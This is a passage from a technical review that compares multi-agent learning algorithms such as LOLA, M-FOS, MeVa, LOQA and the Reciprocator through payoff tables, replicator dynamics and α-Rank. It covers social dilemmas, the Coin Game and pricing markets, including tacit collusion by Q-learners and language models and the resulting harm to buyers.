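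FMTL needs both goals. A learner that optimizes only the total payoff tends to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploits it. A learner that optimizes only fairness tends to reach payoffs that are equal but low.

McAvoy and colleagues put the average payoffs after n learning steps into a two-by-two table and applied replicator dynamics. The result depends on n:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over. FMTL would be better for everyone if everyone used it, but a selfish learner does better still against FMTL.
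- With somewhat more steps, either learner can hold on once it is common.
- After about 60 steps, FMTL takes over even from a very small initial share.

FMTL can spread because selfish learners do poorly when paired with each other. An FMTL user earns less than its selfish partner, but more than a second selfish learner would earn in its place. The same reasoning suggests that FMTL would spread more easily on a network where people deal mainly with a few neighbours, because groups of FMTL users do better than groups of selfish learners. McAvoy and colleagues' calculations support this.

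The 60-step threshold applies to payoffs at that point in learning. An average over all steps would include FMTL's early losses, so FMTL would probably need a longer match to come out ahead.

FMTL also took over in the other tested versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in the stag hunt, and in one version of the snowdrift game, which ranks its outcomes in the same order as chicken. It did not always take over in the other snowdrift game, where players do best by taking turns to cooperate, or in the hero game, where they do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who does which. Selfish learners often settle into fixed roles in these games, with one player always getting the better deal. This is unfair but can give the pair the highest possible total. Replicator dynamics depend only on a learner's average payoff, so if users are equally likely to get either role, the unfairness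 creates no pressure to switch.

There are two reasons for caution. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, usually to maximise FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner, though they got similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout. Their populations also contained only these two learners, with none like M-FOS, which could train specifically to exploit FMTL.

They did test how a fairness-minded learner, FMTL, responds to extortion, by simulating both learners against fixed policies from an earlier experiment with human subjects. Neither FMTL nor the human subjects cooperated fully with the extortioner. Against a strongly generous program, the subjects raised their cooperation from about 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three. Against a strongly extortionate one, they finished at 33%, even though full cooperation would have earned them the most money. This difference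 in cooperation disappeared when subjects knew they were playing a computer. Each group had only 16 subjects, but the results suggest that extortion would earn lower payoffs in a population whose members care about fairness.

### Learning from moves not made

The learners in these studies also differ in how they use what they observe. *A numerical analysis of the evolutionary stability of learning rules* (Josephson, 2008) uses a model by Camerer and Ho to compare a family of learners that range from reinforcement learning to a version of fictitious play. Reinforcement learning updates only the value of the action the player took. The version of fictitious play gives the payoffs that other actions would have earned the same weight as real payoffs. Learners in between give those hypothetical payoffs less weight than real ones.

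Roughly, a learning algorithm is evolutionarily stable if a small group using a different one can't do better and spread. In simulations of three types of two-action games, Josephson found that only algorithms giving high or intermediate weight to hypothetical payoffs were stable, and that which weights were stable depended on the game. *A Numerical Analysis of the Evolutionary Stability of Learning Rules*, a 2001 working paper, reached the stronger conclusion that learning from beliefs about the opponent was stable in almost all cases and reinforcement learning was unstable in almost all.

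This is consistent with the strong record of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in some of the earlier tournaments, because a good average against a fixed set of opponents doesn't show that a learner could resist a slightly different version of itself.

### When learners keep changing partners

Replicator dynamics assume that each pair plays a separate match, so a learner's average payoff is a weighted average of entries in the table. That assumption fails if a learner carries what it learned with one partner into its next match.

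*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 learners of this kind. At every step, the program paired the learners at random, each pair played one round, and each learner then updated its policy. Some populations used policy gradient, which is naive learning, and others used LOLA. The learners never switched algorithms, so the experiment shows how each algorithm affects a population but not which one would spread.

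In the stag hunt, naive learners all ended up hunting hare, while LOLA learners all ended up hunting stag. In mixed populations, enough LOLA learners could lead the naive learners to hunt stag too. This is good for the population but doesn't necessarily help LOLA spread, because once everyone hunts stag, a naive learner earns as much as a LOLA learner and its user has no reason to switch.

A pairwise test would have been misleading in hawk-dove, a game much like chicken. Two LOLA learners that always play each other end up choosing the aggressive action 70% of the time, and both earn less than two naive learners would. In a large population, most LOLA learners instead became almost always aggressive or almost always peaceful, and the population's average behaviour matched the game's mixed equilibrium, as it did with naive learners. The only difference was that LOLA populations took longer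 to settle. In a population split evenly between the two algorithms, LOLA learners were no more likely than naive ones to become aggressive.

In rock-paper-scissors, naive learners split into three groups, each almost always playing a single move, whereas LOLA learners all learned to choose among the three moves at random. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the split partly to how the policies represent probabilities, because a policy nearly certain of one move receives very small gradients towards the others. They also point out that the average behaviour depends on random pairing. In hawk-dove, fixed pairs would each have settled into one aggressive and one peaceful player.

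### A random player that survives

Rock-paper-scissors is also the base game in *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, a preprint by Deng, Xu and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed. The study compares 54 agents of 18 types in matches of 500 rounds. Most keep learning during the match, including neural networks that try to predict the opponent's next move. A few follow fixed rules.

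The best agent depended on the opponents. Small recurrent networks took the first three places among the 54 agents, mainly by exploiting predictable opponents. In a pool of 19 agents, an actor-critic learner, which learns both a policy and an estimate of its value, scored about four times as much as the recurrent networks. That pool also contained 177 cycles in which one type beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first.

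When Deng and colleagues applied α-Rank to the 18 types in the smaller pool, the random player came first, with 11.2%. They suggest that avoiding heavy losses helps a strategy survive when there are many cycles. But their payoffs are total scores over 500 rounds, so even with α = 0.1, a mutant with a 50-point advantage would take over about 99% of the time. At that value of α, α-Rank hardly distinguishes a heavy loss from a moderate one.

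Chance may have played a larger part. A player who moves at random has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent. Over ten matches of 500 rounds, luck would typically move its average score about six points away from zero, which is probably enough for α-Rank to treat some opponents as better than it and others as worse.

Under replicator dynamics, the random player would neither spread nor die out, because it earns zero, which is always the population average in a zero-sum game. An exploiter can spread by displacing the players it beats, but it can't directly displace the random player because it can't win anything from random play.

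### When exploiters take over

The table below applies the two comparisons from the start of this section to M-FOS, Bully and MeVa, the far-sighted learner that changes its policy gradually. The exploiter can enter if the first number in its row is larger than the second, and can keep the population if the third is larger than the fourth. The last column gives the result if only the two learners in that row are present.

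| Exploiter and rival | Exploiter against rival | Rival against itself | Exploiter against itself | Rival against exploiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −1.09 | −1.01 | −2.09 | M-FOS takes over |
| M-FOS (PPO only) and LOLA | −1.03 | −1.09 | −1.01 | −1.02 | M-FOS takes over |
| MeVa and NL | −0.55 | −1.99 | −1.05 | −2.00 | MeVa takes over |
| MeVa and LOLA | −1.15 | −1.04 | −1.05 | −1.03 | LOLA takes over |
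| Bully and FP | 3.116 | 2.950 | 2.696 | 3.081 | 30% Bully, 70% FP |
| Bully and BRFP | 2.871 | 2.906 | 2.696 | 2.797 | BRFP takes over |

M-FOS can remain dominant in a population because it cooperates with its own copies while severely harming LOLA. S++, which did very well in Crandall and colleagues' tournament, similarly exploits learners that give in but cooperates with its own copies. Bully cannot cooperate with its copies, so it can do well only by exploiting other algorithms.

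MeVa's success depends on having naive learners to exploit. In a population of 90% naive learners, 5% LOLA and 5% MeVa, MeVa averages −0.61, LOLA −1.33 and the naive learners −1.96, so MeVa spreads fastest. But once MeVa has replaced almost all of the others and naive learners are down to about 2%, LOLA starts to score higher than MeVa and slowly replaces it.

That last step depends on a difference of 0.02 between LOLA's payoff against MeVa and MeVa's payoff against itself, and the standard errors could be at least that large. If MeVa's true payoff against itself is the higher of the two, MeVa could remain dominant once it had taken over the population.

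The resources needed to run a learner could also decide such close cases. Dziubinski and Roy (2012), in *Popularity of reinforcement-based and belief-based learning models*, use replicator dynamics in which players choose between a learner that makes predictions but has a penalty deducted from its payoff and a simpler one with no penalty. Lu and colleagues' payoffs don't account for the long training M-FOS needs against each opponent. With only the PPO results, an extra penalty on M-FOS of more than 0.01 a round would let LOLA back into a population of M-FOS users, and one above 0.06 would keep M-FOS from entering a population of LOLA users. With the genetic algorithm's results included, LOLA could return only if the penalty on M-FOS were more than 1.08 a round.

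## Do the results carry over to larger environments and to markets?

In the games behind most of these tables, a policy consists of five probabilities. The Coin Game is a harder test, because a player has to learn how to reach a coin before it can learn whose coins to leave alone. Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS in this game with a naive learner that trains a neural network with PPO. The table gives the row learner's score.

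| | Against PPO | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.25 | −24.62 |
| M-FOS | 44.26 | 20.56 |

The PPO learner scores 28.87 points less with M-FOS than with a copy of itself. Lu and colleagues write that two PPO learners pick up coins regardless of colour and can expect to score zero, which doesn't quite match the 4.25 in their table. With zero as the baseline instead of 4.25, the loss is still 24.62 points.

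In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner's loss was about a sixth of the gap between the two self-play scores, and a rerun couldn't confirm the loss. In the Coin Game, the loss was almost 1.8 times the gap.

The scoring rules give some idea of how M-FOS does this. A player's score can fall below zero only if the other player takes its coins, and each coin taken subtracts 2 points. The PPO learner averaged −24.62, so it must have lost at least 12 coins per match to M-FOS on average. As the match went on, a growing share of the coins that the PPO learner picked up were its own colour. M-FOS apparently led the PPO learner to leave M-FOS's coins alone while M-FOS kept taking the PPO learner's. The match allows only 16 updates, which may be too few for the PPO learner to learn to retaliate.

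This table has only two learners. Lu and colleagues left out two other shaping methods, LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG, because earlier work had found that neither achieved significant results even in a simplified Coin Game where the players share their rewards. The experiment therefore shows that M-FOS can exploit a naive learner in a larger game, but not whether it can still exploit LOLA.

### Later shapers

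Later researchers mostly wanted policies that cooperate in the Coin Game without being exploited. Zhao and colleagues introduced POLA in 2022, a version of LOLA that limits how much each update can change a player's behaviour, rather than its network's parameters. Two networks that play identically but represent their policies differently should therefore learn the same way. Like LOLA, POLA looks only a few updates ahead.

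Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid predicting the partner's updates altogether. LOQA assumes that the partner tends to choose actions it values highly, so that it takes action b in situation s with probability

π₂(b | s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(Q₂(s, b′)),

where Q₂(s, b) is the partner's expected return from that action. The learner's own policy affects this return. If it retaliates whenever the partner takes one of its coins, taking those coins becomes less valuable to the partner and the predicted probability falls. LOQA adjusts its policy to move these probabilities in its own favour, using the same kind of gradient estimate as ordinary reinforcement learning.

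*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the agent against a "detective", a second network that learns to give the best response to the agent's current policy. The detective gets its information about that policy by simulating short continuations of the game between the agent and a random player. The agent then follows the gradient of its own score through the detective's responses. Training also includes self-play, because without it the agent learns something close to extortion and doesn't cooperate with itself.

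The next table combines the two papers' results for a Coin Game on a 3 by 3 grid. The scores are averages per step, whereas Lu and colleagues' scores must be totals over several episodes.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | Against a player who always takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |

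All of these policies had finished training and stayed fixed during the test. The scores show that the three methods produce something like tit-for-tat, which cooperates with itself and loses little to a greedy player. They don't show what happens to a partner that is still learning, so they can't be compared with the −24.62 that a PPO learner scores against M-FOS.

The Best Response Shaping experiments also included an opponent that adapts by searching. Before each move, it simulates many continuations against the agent's actual policy and picks the most profitable action. This opponent cooperated fully with agents trained by Best Response Shaping. Against POLA, it earned more by taking some of POLA's coins than it would have by always cooperating. POLA's good results against a greedy player and against itself had not revealed this weakness. However, this kind of search measures how much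 an opponent can take from the agent, not how much the agent takes from a slow learner.

### Larger grids

Retaliation takes more moves on a larger grid, so an agent is less likely to discover it by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, with three training runs each. To pass their strictest threshold, an agent had to score at least 0.2 with a copy of itself and at least −0.2 against a player who takes every coin, after an adjustment for the longer distances.

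Every LOQA run passed on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of the three runs passed on the largest grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3 by 3. LOQA also reached the easier thresholds at least ten times faster.

The comparison favours LOQA in some ways. The researchers set the strictest threshold high because LOQA scored much higher than the others on large grids. They kept the published settings for POLA and M-FOS on every grid, but gave LOQA larger batches to reduce noise. The threshold also has little to do with M-FOS's main use, since neither part of the threshold involves a learning partner. An M-FOS agent could miss the threshold on a 5 by 5 grid and still be very good at exploiting a naive learner there.

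### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, again consider partners that learn during the match. They object that M-FOS has to train over many matches, with the opponent reset to its initial policy each time, and that a real opponent with conflicting interests would probably not agree to this. They also note that LOQA has only been shown to influence other LOQA learners.

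Their agent, the Reciprocator, is an ordinary reinforcement learner with an extra reward. It estimates how much each action changes the other player's expected return, compared with what the acting player would do on average. Let I₂₁ be the partner's influence on the Reciprocator's return in the current step, and I₁₂ the Reciprocator's influence on the partner's. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance,

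B(t) = B(t − 1) + I₂₁ − I₁₂,

and at each step receives the extra reward

B(t − 1) × I₁₂.

Suppose the balance is zero and the partner takes a coin that lowers the Reciprocator's expected return by 2. The balance falls to −2. If the Reciprocator's next move lowers the partner's expected return by 2, the extra reward is (−2) × (−2) = 4, and the balance returns to zero. After a favour the balance is positive, so helping the partner earns the extra reward instead. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own influence from the balance keeps the agent from punishing one offence forever.

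The estimates of average behaviour change slowly because they draw on many earlier episodes. If they followed the partner's latest policy too closely, the partner could behave badly until that seemed normal, then get credit for a small improvement.

Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led selfish naive learners to mutually beneficial behaviour while both were learning, and resisted exploitation by more complex shapers. Influencing a partner in a larger game may therefore not require long practice against that partner. The Reciprocator also has a built-in reward for returning favours, which M-FOS lacks.

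### Choosing a pricing algorithm

In a market, two sellers who cooperate are colluding. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that pairs of Q-learners can learn to charge high prices without communicating, but the learning took about 1.5 million rounds. At one price change every 15 minutes, that would take nearly 43 years. A firm would more likely train its algorithm in advance and let it adapt to the actual competitor. Yuhong Luo, Daniel Schoepflin and Xintong Wang examine this situation in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*.

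Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in each round. Firm j sells the quantity

dⱼ = exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) / (exp(a₀/μ) + Σₖ exp((aₖ − pₖ)/μ)),

where pⱼ is its price, aⱼ the quality of its product, a₀ the appeal of buying nothing, and μ a measure of how different the products are. Its profit is (pⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ, where cⱼ is the cost per unit. In most of the experiments, a firm chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price up to the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. Each firm's policy can respond to both prices from the previous round.

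The collusion index places the firms' average profit r on a scale between these two outcomes:

CoI = (r − r_comp) / (r_mono − r_comp).

It is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. With a unit cost of 1, those profits are 0.22 and 0.34 per firm.

A firm in this meta-game chooses a meta-strategy, which combines a type of pretrained policy with a rule for updating it. Luo and colleagues sort the policies with two measures. The first is how much a policy earns with the partner it trained with. The second is how much it earns against an opponent that has found the best response to it. They use three groups, defined by thirds of the pretrained policies:

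- "Less colluding" policies are in the bottom third on the first measure and the middle third on the second.
- "Colluding" policies are in the top third on the first and the bottom third on the second, so they cooperate with a familiar partner but are easy to exploit.
- "Robustly colluding" policies are in the top third on both.

Some meta-strategies start from a random policy instead. The update rule is mainly a learning rate, and the rates for Q-learning were 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

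In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that always cooperates would count as colluding, and tit-for-tat as robustly colluding.

To build a table, Luo and colleagues first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners. They then drew one policy for each of ten meta-strategies and played every combination of policies from 100 drawn starting pairs of prices. They did this 40 times, for 4,000 runs per cell. If two policies had trained together or were identical, they drew again, since the firms might otherwise appear to collude only because their algorithms had already coordinated. They calculated uniform scores, NE-regret and the highest-entropy equilibrium, much as Li and Wellman do.

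Redrawing changed the results. Most pairs of policies that had trained separately earned less than the competitive profit when they couldn't adapt, whereas policies that had trained together could exceed 80% on the collusion index with little or no adaptation.

### When collusion survives

The next table shows how often firms choose each type of Q-learning policy in the highest-entropy equilibrium. Matches last 10,000 rounds, or about three months of price changes, unless otherwise noted. The last column is an approximate collusion index, calculated from the rounded average profits that Luo and colleagues report.

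| Setting | Less colluding | Colluding | Robustly colluding | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1 | 0% | 49% | 51% | 35% |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | 17% | 0% | 83% | 20% |
| Both costs 1, pessimistic start | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Both costs 0.8 | 23% | 25% | 53% | 20% |
| Costs 1 and 0.8, high-cost firm | 0% | 24% | 76% | 28% for the pair |
| Costs 1 and 0.8, low-cost firm | 100% | 0% | 0% | 28% for the pair |

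In the first setting, Luo and colleagues found about 50% collusion in the mixed equilibrium and about 70% in another equilibrium, where both firms choose a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5. These figures are running averages over 100 rounds. The lower figure in the table averages the whole match, so it probably includes a period when the algorithms were still adapting to each other. Profits from that early period also matter to a firm deciding whether to use such an algorithm.

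Firms prefer policies that are hard to exploit from the start if they have only a month to adapt, or if the Q-learners begin with pessimistic estimates, set as if the other firm will compete. Lower costs reduce collusion even though they leave more profit to share, because they make undercutting the other firm more tempting.

Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 75.9% between firms with even more unequal costs, but both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings. When each firm can choose its own, the low-cost firm chooses to compete. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion then no longer persists, but their payoff table suggests that some remains, because the high-cost firm earns an average profit of about 0.19 and the low-cost firm 0.36, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition.

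The exact equilibrium also depends on which learning rates are available. When Luo and colleagues compared colluding and robustly colluding policies at five rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the highest-entropy equilibrium contained only robustly colluding policies, at rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Firms still colluded, with an index of about 40%, but the policy that had achieved 70% in the first experiment was no longer an equilibrium choice.

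### UCB and language models

The second algorithm, UCB, keeps an average profit for each price after each pair of previous prices. It then chooses the price with the highest value of

average profit + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is how often it has tried that price in the current situation and N is how often it has been in that situation. The second term favours prices it has rarely tried.

UCB policies colluded more with each other than Q-learners did, and both colluding and robustly colluding policies appeared in the equilibrium. But the UCB policies were easier to exploit. A Q-learner with a random starting policy, which did badly against other Q-learners, became one of the best choices once Luo and colleagues added it to the UCB table. At the highest-entropy equilibrium, firms chose it 48% of the time, though a firm that knew only its ranking among Q-learners would have rejected it.

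The third group consists of language models, mainly GPT-5 mini. The model's weights stay fixed, and it adapts through its prompt, which contains the history of prices and profits and the plans and insights the model wrote in the previous round. Luo and colleagues varied the starting policy by giving the model a history of earlier play against a copy of itself, a robustly colluding Q-learner or tit-for-tat, or no history at all. They varied how it adapted by adding advice, for example to predict the other firm's strategy and respond to it.

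Of the six combinations Luo and colleagues analysed, two were equilibrium choices. In one, the model had a history with the robustly colluding Q-learner and no added advice. In the other, it had a history with tit-for-tat and the advice to predict and respond. These models earned average profits of between 0.29 and 0.31 with copies of themselves and with each other. Luo and colleagues describe this as close to perfect collusion, though it corresponds to a collusion index of roughly 60% to 75%.

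Without any history or advice, the model usually charged the competitive price, but Fish and colleagues had earlier found that language models colluded when given a similar prompt. Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat that experiment because the original models were no longer available. They left GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, out of the main table because it mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its history.

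The model with the tit-for-tat history could also restore cooperation after a long price war by trying high prices until certain opponents followed. The model with the Q-learning history usually gave up after the other firm defected, so the two models earned different amounts against some opponents. A test of whether the models collude from a friendly start would miss this difference.

### Who loses when the learners cooperate?

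Exploitation still occurs in these markets. In the first Q-learning experiment, a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5 earned 0.28 with a copy of itself but 0.24 with a robustly colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.05. By the harm measure used for M-FOS, the robust policy reduced its partner's payoff by 0.04 a round. The robust policy itself earned 0.28, which to two decimal places is what the colluding policy would have earned in its place, so a firm facing the colluding policy would have no selfish reason to choose the one that left its partner better off.

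Even so, both firms earned more than the competitive profit of 0.22. The extra profit comes from buyers, who are not players in the meta-game and so have no payoff in its table.

The demand formula gives the buyers' loss. The next table uses the values in Luo and colleagues' language-model prompts, with both firms charging the same price. Buyer surplus, a standard measure of how much buyers gain from being able to buy the products, is μ ln(1 + Σₖ exp((aₖ − pₖ)/μ)) in this model. All amounts are per potential customer.

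| Outcome | Price | Profit per firm | Share of customers who buy | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.22 | 94% | 0.72 |
| 70% collusion | 1.70 | 0.30 | 87% | 0.51 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.34 | 73% | 0.33 |

Moving from competition to monopoly raises the firms' combined profit by about 0.23 but costs buyers 0.39, because some pay more and others stop buying. A payoff table would show only the firms' gain, so every score based on it would show the change as an improvement for all the firms and leave out the buyers' loss.

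An evaluator can reasonably take high self-play scores as a good sign in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, but in a pricing game they may be a reason to reject the algorithm. An experimenter could report buyer surplus next to each pair of profits without running more matches, since the prices are already recorded.

### What a larger table costs

Doubling the number of meta-strategies almost quadruples the number of pairings. The computation is manageable for Q-learning. Ten meta-strategies make 55 pairings, and running each pairing 4,000 times for 10,000 rounds takes 2.2 billion rounds in total. Each round needs only a few simple calculations, because the policy is a table of 225 situations and 15 prices.

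Training neural networks is much slower. In the LOQA experiments on the smallest grid, POLA trained for eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and LOQA for two. Aghajohari and colleagues trained each Best Response Shaping agent for 48 hours on half of a similar processor. If every co-learning match took eight hours, running ten matches for each pairing of ten learners would take 4,400 hours. Training each learner separately ten times and then pairing the trained policies would take about 800 hours, plus time for the test matches, which are much shorter. This helps explain why the later Coin Game experiments tested fixed policies.

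M-FOS also has to train against each opponent beforehand, which takes longer in a larger environment because each match does. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the number of samples such a method needs can grow exponentially.

Language models are expensive to use even without training. Luo and colleagues limited the models to four prices, 50 rounds and 40 runs per pairing, and attribute the small number of prices to the cost of access. Their six combinations still form 21 pairings, which require up to 84,000 requests to a model. Repeating the Q-learning design with ten such combinations would take 4.4 billion requests.

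Adding players increases the number of cells as well. If N players choose from the same n learners and their roles are interchangeable, the number of different groups is

(n + N − 1)! / (N! (n − 1)!).

With four learners, there are 10 possible groups of two players, 35 of four and 286 of ten. If the players have different roles, such as firms with different costs, there are nᴺ combinations for n learners and N players, which is more than a million for four learners and ten firms. A Q-learner's table also grows with the number of firms. With 15 prices, the learner has to distinguish 225 situations when there are two firms and 3,375 when there are three.

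Some cells would remain empty even with unlimited computing power. The search-based opponent in the Best Response Shaping experiments chooses a move by simulating the other player's policy. If both players did this, each would have to simulate the other's simulation, and neither would ever finish choosing a move.

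## How far can a payoff table over learners be trusted?

Repeating a pairing takes much less compute in the matrix games than in the Coin Game, and three papers report scores for some of the same pairings, which the next table compares. Where two numbers appear, the first is the score of the learner named first, and a single number is a self-play score.

| Game and pairing | Foerster and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues |
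|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, NL with NL | −1.99 | −1.98 | −1.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA with LOLA | −1.04 | −1.09 | −1.04 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA with NL | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.36, −1.38 |
| Chicken, LOLA with LOLA | – | −85.96 | −1.64 |
| Chicken, LOLA with NL | – | 0.94, −0.97 | 0.38, −0.40 |
| Chicken, LOLA with M-MAML | – | 0.40, −0.42 | −0.80, 0.78 |
| Chicken, M-MAML with NL | – | 0.27, −0.27 | 0.98, −0.99 |

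The papers agree closely on self-play in the prisoner's dilemma, but not on how far LOLA outscores a naive learner. Its lead is 0.26 in the first paper, 0.22 in the second and 0.02 in the third. The third paper reports a standard error of 0.01 for each payoff, so LOLA may not lead there.

Two conclusions hold on all three sets of numbers. A player choosing between the two learners should pick LOLA, and the naive learner does better with LOLA than with a copy of itself, by 0.45, 0.46 and 0.61. But the single-population version of α-Rank uses only which learner wins the match, so under strong selection its ranking of this pair would depend on that 0.02.

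In chicken, the two papers differ even on which algorithm wins. LOLA beats M-MAML in the results from Lu and colleagues, but loses to it by a wider margin in those from Cooijmans and colleagues. If players can choose only among NL, LOLA and M-MAML, the first set of results gives an equilibrium in which one player picks LOLA and the other picks M-MAML. In the second set, M-MAML earns the most against every opponent, so both players pick it.

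### Learning rates, starting policies and horizons

The next table compares the settings of the two later papers. Cooijmans and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − 0.96 before taking gradients, so their learning rate of 25 has the same effect as a rate of 1 in the other paper. The table converts their rates to the other paper's scale, assuming the same discount factor in every game.

| Setting | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues |
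|---|---|---|
| Starting policies | Sigmoid of standard normal draws | Same |
| Learning rate, prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate, chicken | 1 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, matching pennies | 0.1 | 1 |
| Updates per match | 100 | 300 |

The learning rate probably explains most of the disagreement in chicken. Cooijmans and colleagues lowered it for that game because the payoffs are so large. LOLA's update has a naive part proportional to δ and a shaping part proportional to δη. Dividing both step sizes by 25 makes the naive part 25 times smaller and the shaping part 625 times smaller, so the learner is slower and puts 25 times less relative weight on influencing its opponent.

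With the larger steps, LOLA's first update can push its probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the sigmoid is almost flat. Later gradients are too small to bring them back. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that after one update LOLA tends to drive straight, and keeps doing so whatever the opponent does.

The self-play scores also show how often two LOLA learners crash. The two players' payoffs in chicken sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, which costs each player 100. An average of −85.96 therefore means they crashed in about 86% of rounds, and −1.64 means about 1.6%. The standard error of the second figure is 0.37, roughly what one would expect if about one pair in 60 crashed in almost every round and the others almost never did. Smaller steps seem to make this constant crashing rare but not eliminate it.

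LOLA's result against M-MAML may have reversed for the same reason. M-MAML learns an aggressive starting policy, and a LOLA learner that takes small steps can't become aggressive quickly enough to make M-MAML give way.

These explanations don't work for the prisoner's dilemma, where the two papers used equivalent learning rates and the same distribution of starting policies. Foerster and colleagues used a step size of 0.5, half as large, and still got almost the same result as Lu and colleagues.

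The horizon is a more likely cause. If both later papers averaged returns over the whole match and their learners behaved identically for the first 100 updates, LOLA would have to earn about −1.39 over the last 200 updates, and the naive learner about −1.31, to produce the averages over 300. LOLA would have to fall behind after its early lead, which is possible but a little surprising. If the later paper measured only final returns, LOLA's lead would only have to fade. Plotting both payoffs after every update would settle the matter.

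The papers may also have used different versions of LOLA. Lu and colleagues write the update as the gradient of the return after the opponent's next learning step, without the first-order approximation that Foerster and colleagues use. The approximation is close when the opponent's step is small but can be badly wrong when the step is large.

Even within one table, the same name can refer to different learners. When Cooijmans and colleagues retrained M-FOS, they kept the learning rates of Lu and colleagues. If opponents used the same rates as the method being tested, which the description suggests but doesn't state, then the naive learner's steps are 25 times larger against M-FOS than against MeVa in chicken, and ten times smaller in matching pennies. MeVa wins more from the naive learner in matching pennies (0.24, compared with 0.20 for M-FOS), but this could be due to the difference in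 the naive learner's step size.

### A policy tested in the wrong role

The role error that Lu and colleagues made with M-MAML in matching pennies comes from reusing a policy trained for one role in the other, a shortcut that is harmless in the other two games. Let a be player 1's policy and b player 2's, with each player seeing the history from its own side. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken,

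V₂(a, b) = V₁(b, a),

so a policy that does well as player 1 does equally well as player 2. In matching pennies,

V₂(a, b) = −V₁(b, a),

so the same swap reverses the sign of the score.

The mistake is easy to make with methods that need training before the match, because experimenters tend to train them once and save the result. Naive learning and LOLA avoid it because they need no pretraining. A tournament with only one pretrained method is safe as long as that method always takes the same side, but with two, at least one has to train for both sides. Cooijmans and colleagues also ran into this problem, and trained a separate set of M-MAML policies for each side.

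With the roles corrected, M-MAML earned 0.10 from the naive learner and 0.05 from LOLA, compared with 0.01 and −0.02 in the earlier table. MeVa earned 0.30 from LOLA but only 0.01 from M-MAML. In the earlier table, M-FOS's largest profit in matching pennies was 0.22, against M-MAML, but M-MAML may be the hardest of the three opponents to exploit.

Checking that the payoffs add up to zero wouldn't have caught the error, because 0.22 and −0.22 add up to zero. A better check is to replay each saved policy against the opponent it trained with and see whether it gets its training score again.

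Cooijmans and colleagues call the earlier M-MAML results meaningless, but their argument supports this only for matching pennies, because the swap does no harm in a symmetric game. They left M-FOS against M-MAML out of their tables for all three games, so the −0.67 and −1.86 from the prisoner's dilemma still come from a single experiment.

### A row of best replies

The M-FOS row has a problem that no rerun can fix, since each entry comes from a different meta-policy. If φ stands for a meta-policy, the entry against learner j is an attempt to find

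maxᵩ U(φ, j),

and the φ that achieves it can be different for every j.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose someone adds a fourth row called "best reply", which plays paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors. It beats the original three and dominates them all. But nobody could play it in a real game, because the players choose at the same time. M-FOS relies a little less on privileged information, since its opponents reveal their policies as they play, but it too needs to know its opponent in advance.

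The row can be defended as a measure of how exploitable each column's learner is. A score of −0.73 against LOLA shows that some meta-policy can score at least that much against it, and more training could only raise the figure. This is useful to anyone deploying LOLA where an adversary could study it beforehand. Choosing a learner to meet unknown partners instead requires the score of a single meta-policy against all of them.

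A held-out test would measure how much M-FOS gains from training against the opponent it will face. The experimenter would train one M-FOS meta-policy against all but one of the learners in the table, freeze it, and then pair it with the omitted learner. Repeating this for each learner would give a complete row of scores to subtract from the published ones. A harder version would also change the opponent's learning rate and the length of the match.

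M-FOS would probably need a different network for this test. In the matrix games, its meta-policy takes only the two players' current policies as input. That is enough if the opponent is always the same kind of learner, but a naive learner and LOLA would respond differently to the same pair of policies. To tell them apart, M-FOS would have to compare the opponent's policy before and after an update, which requires memory. The version for the Coin Game has a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier episodes.

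One of MeVa's results is close to a held-out test. Cooijmans and colleagues trained MeVa separately against naive learners, LOLA and itself. They also used the models trained against naive learners to play M-MAML, because M-MAML is a naive learner with an unusual starting policy. The next table shows MeVa's payoffs.

| Game | Against NL | Against M-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.55 | −0.53 |
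| Matching pennies | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Chicken | 0.96 | 0.17 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa exploits M-MAML's unfamiliar starting policies just as well as random ones. In the other two games, it loses most of its profit. M-MAML may be harder to exploit in those games, and measuring how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity would require a MeVa model trained against M-MAML.

### The choice of entrants

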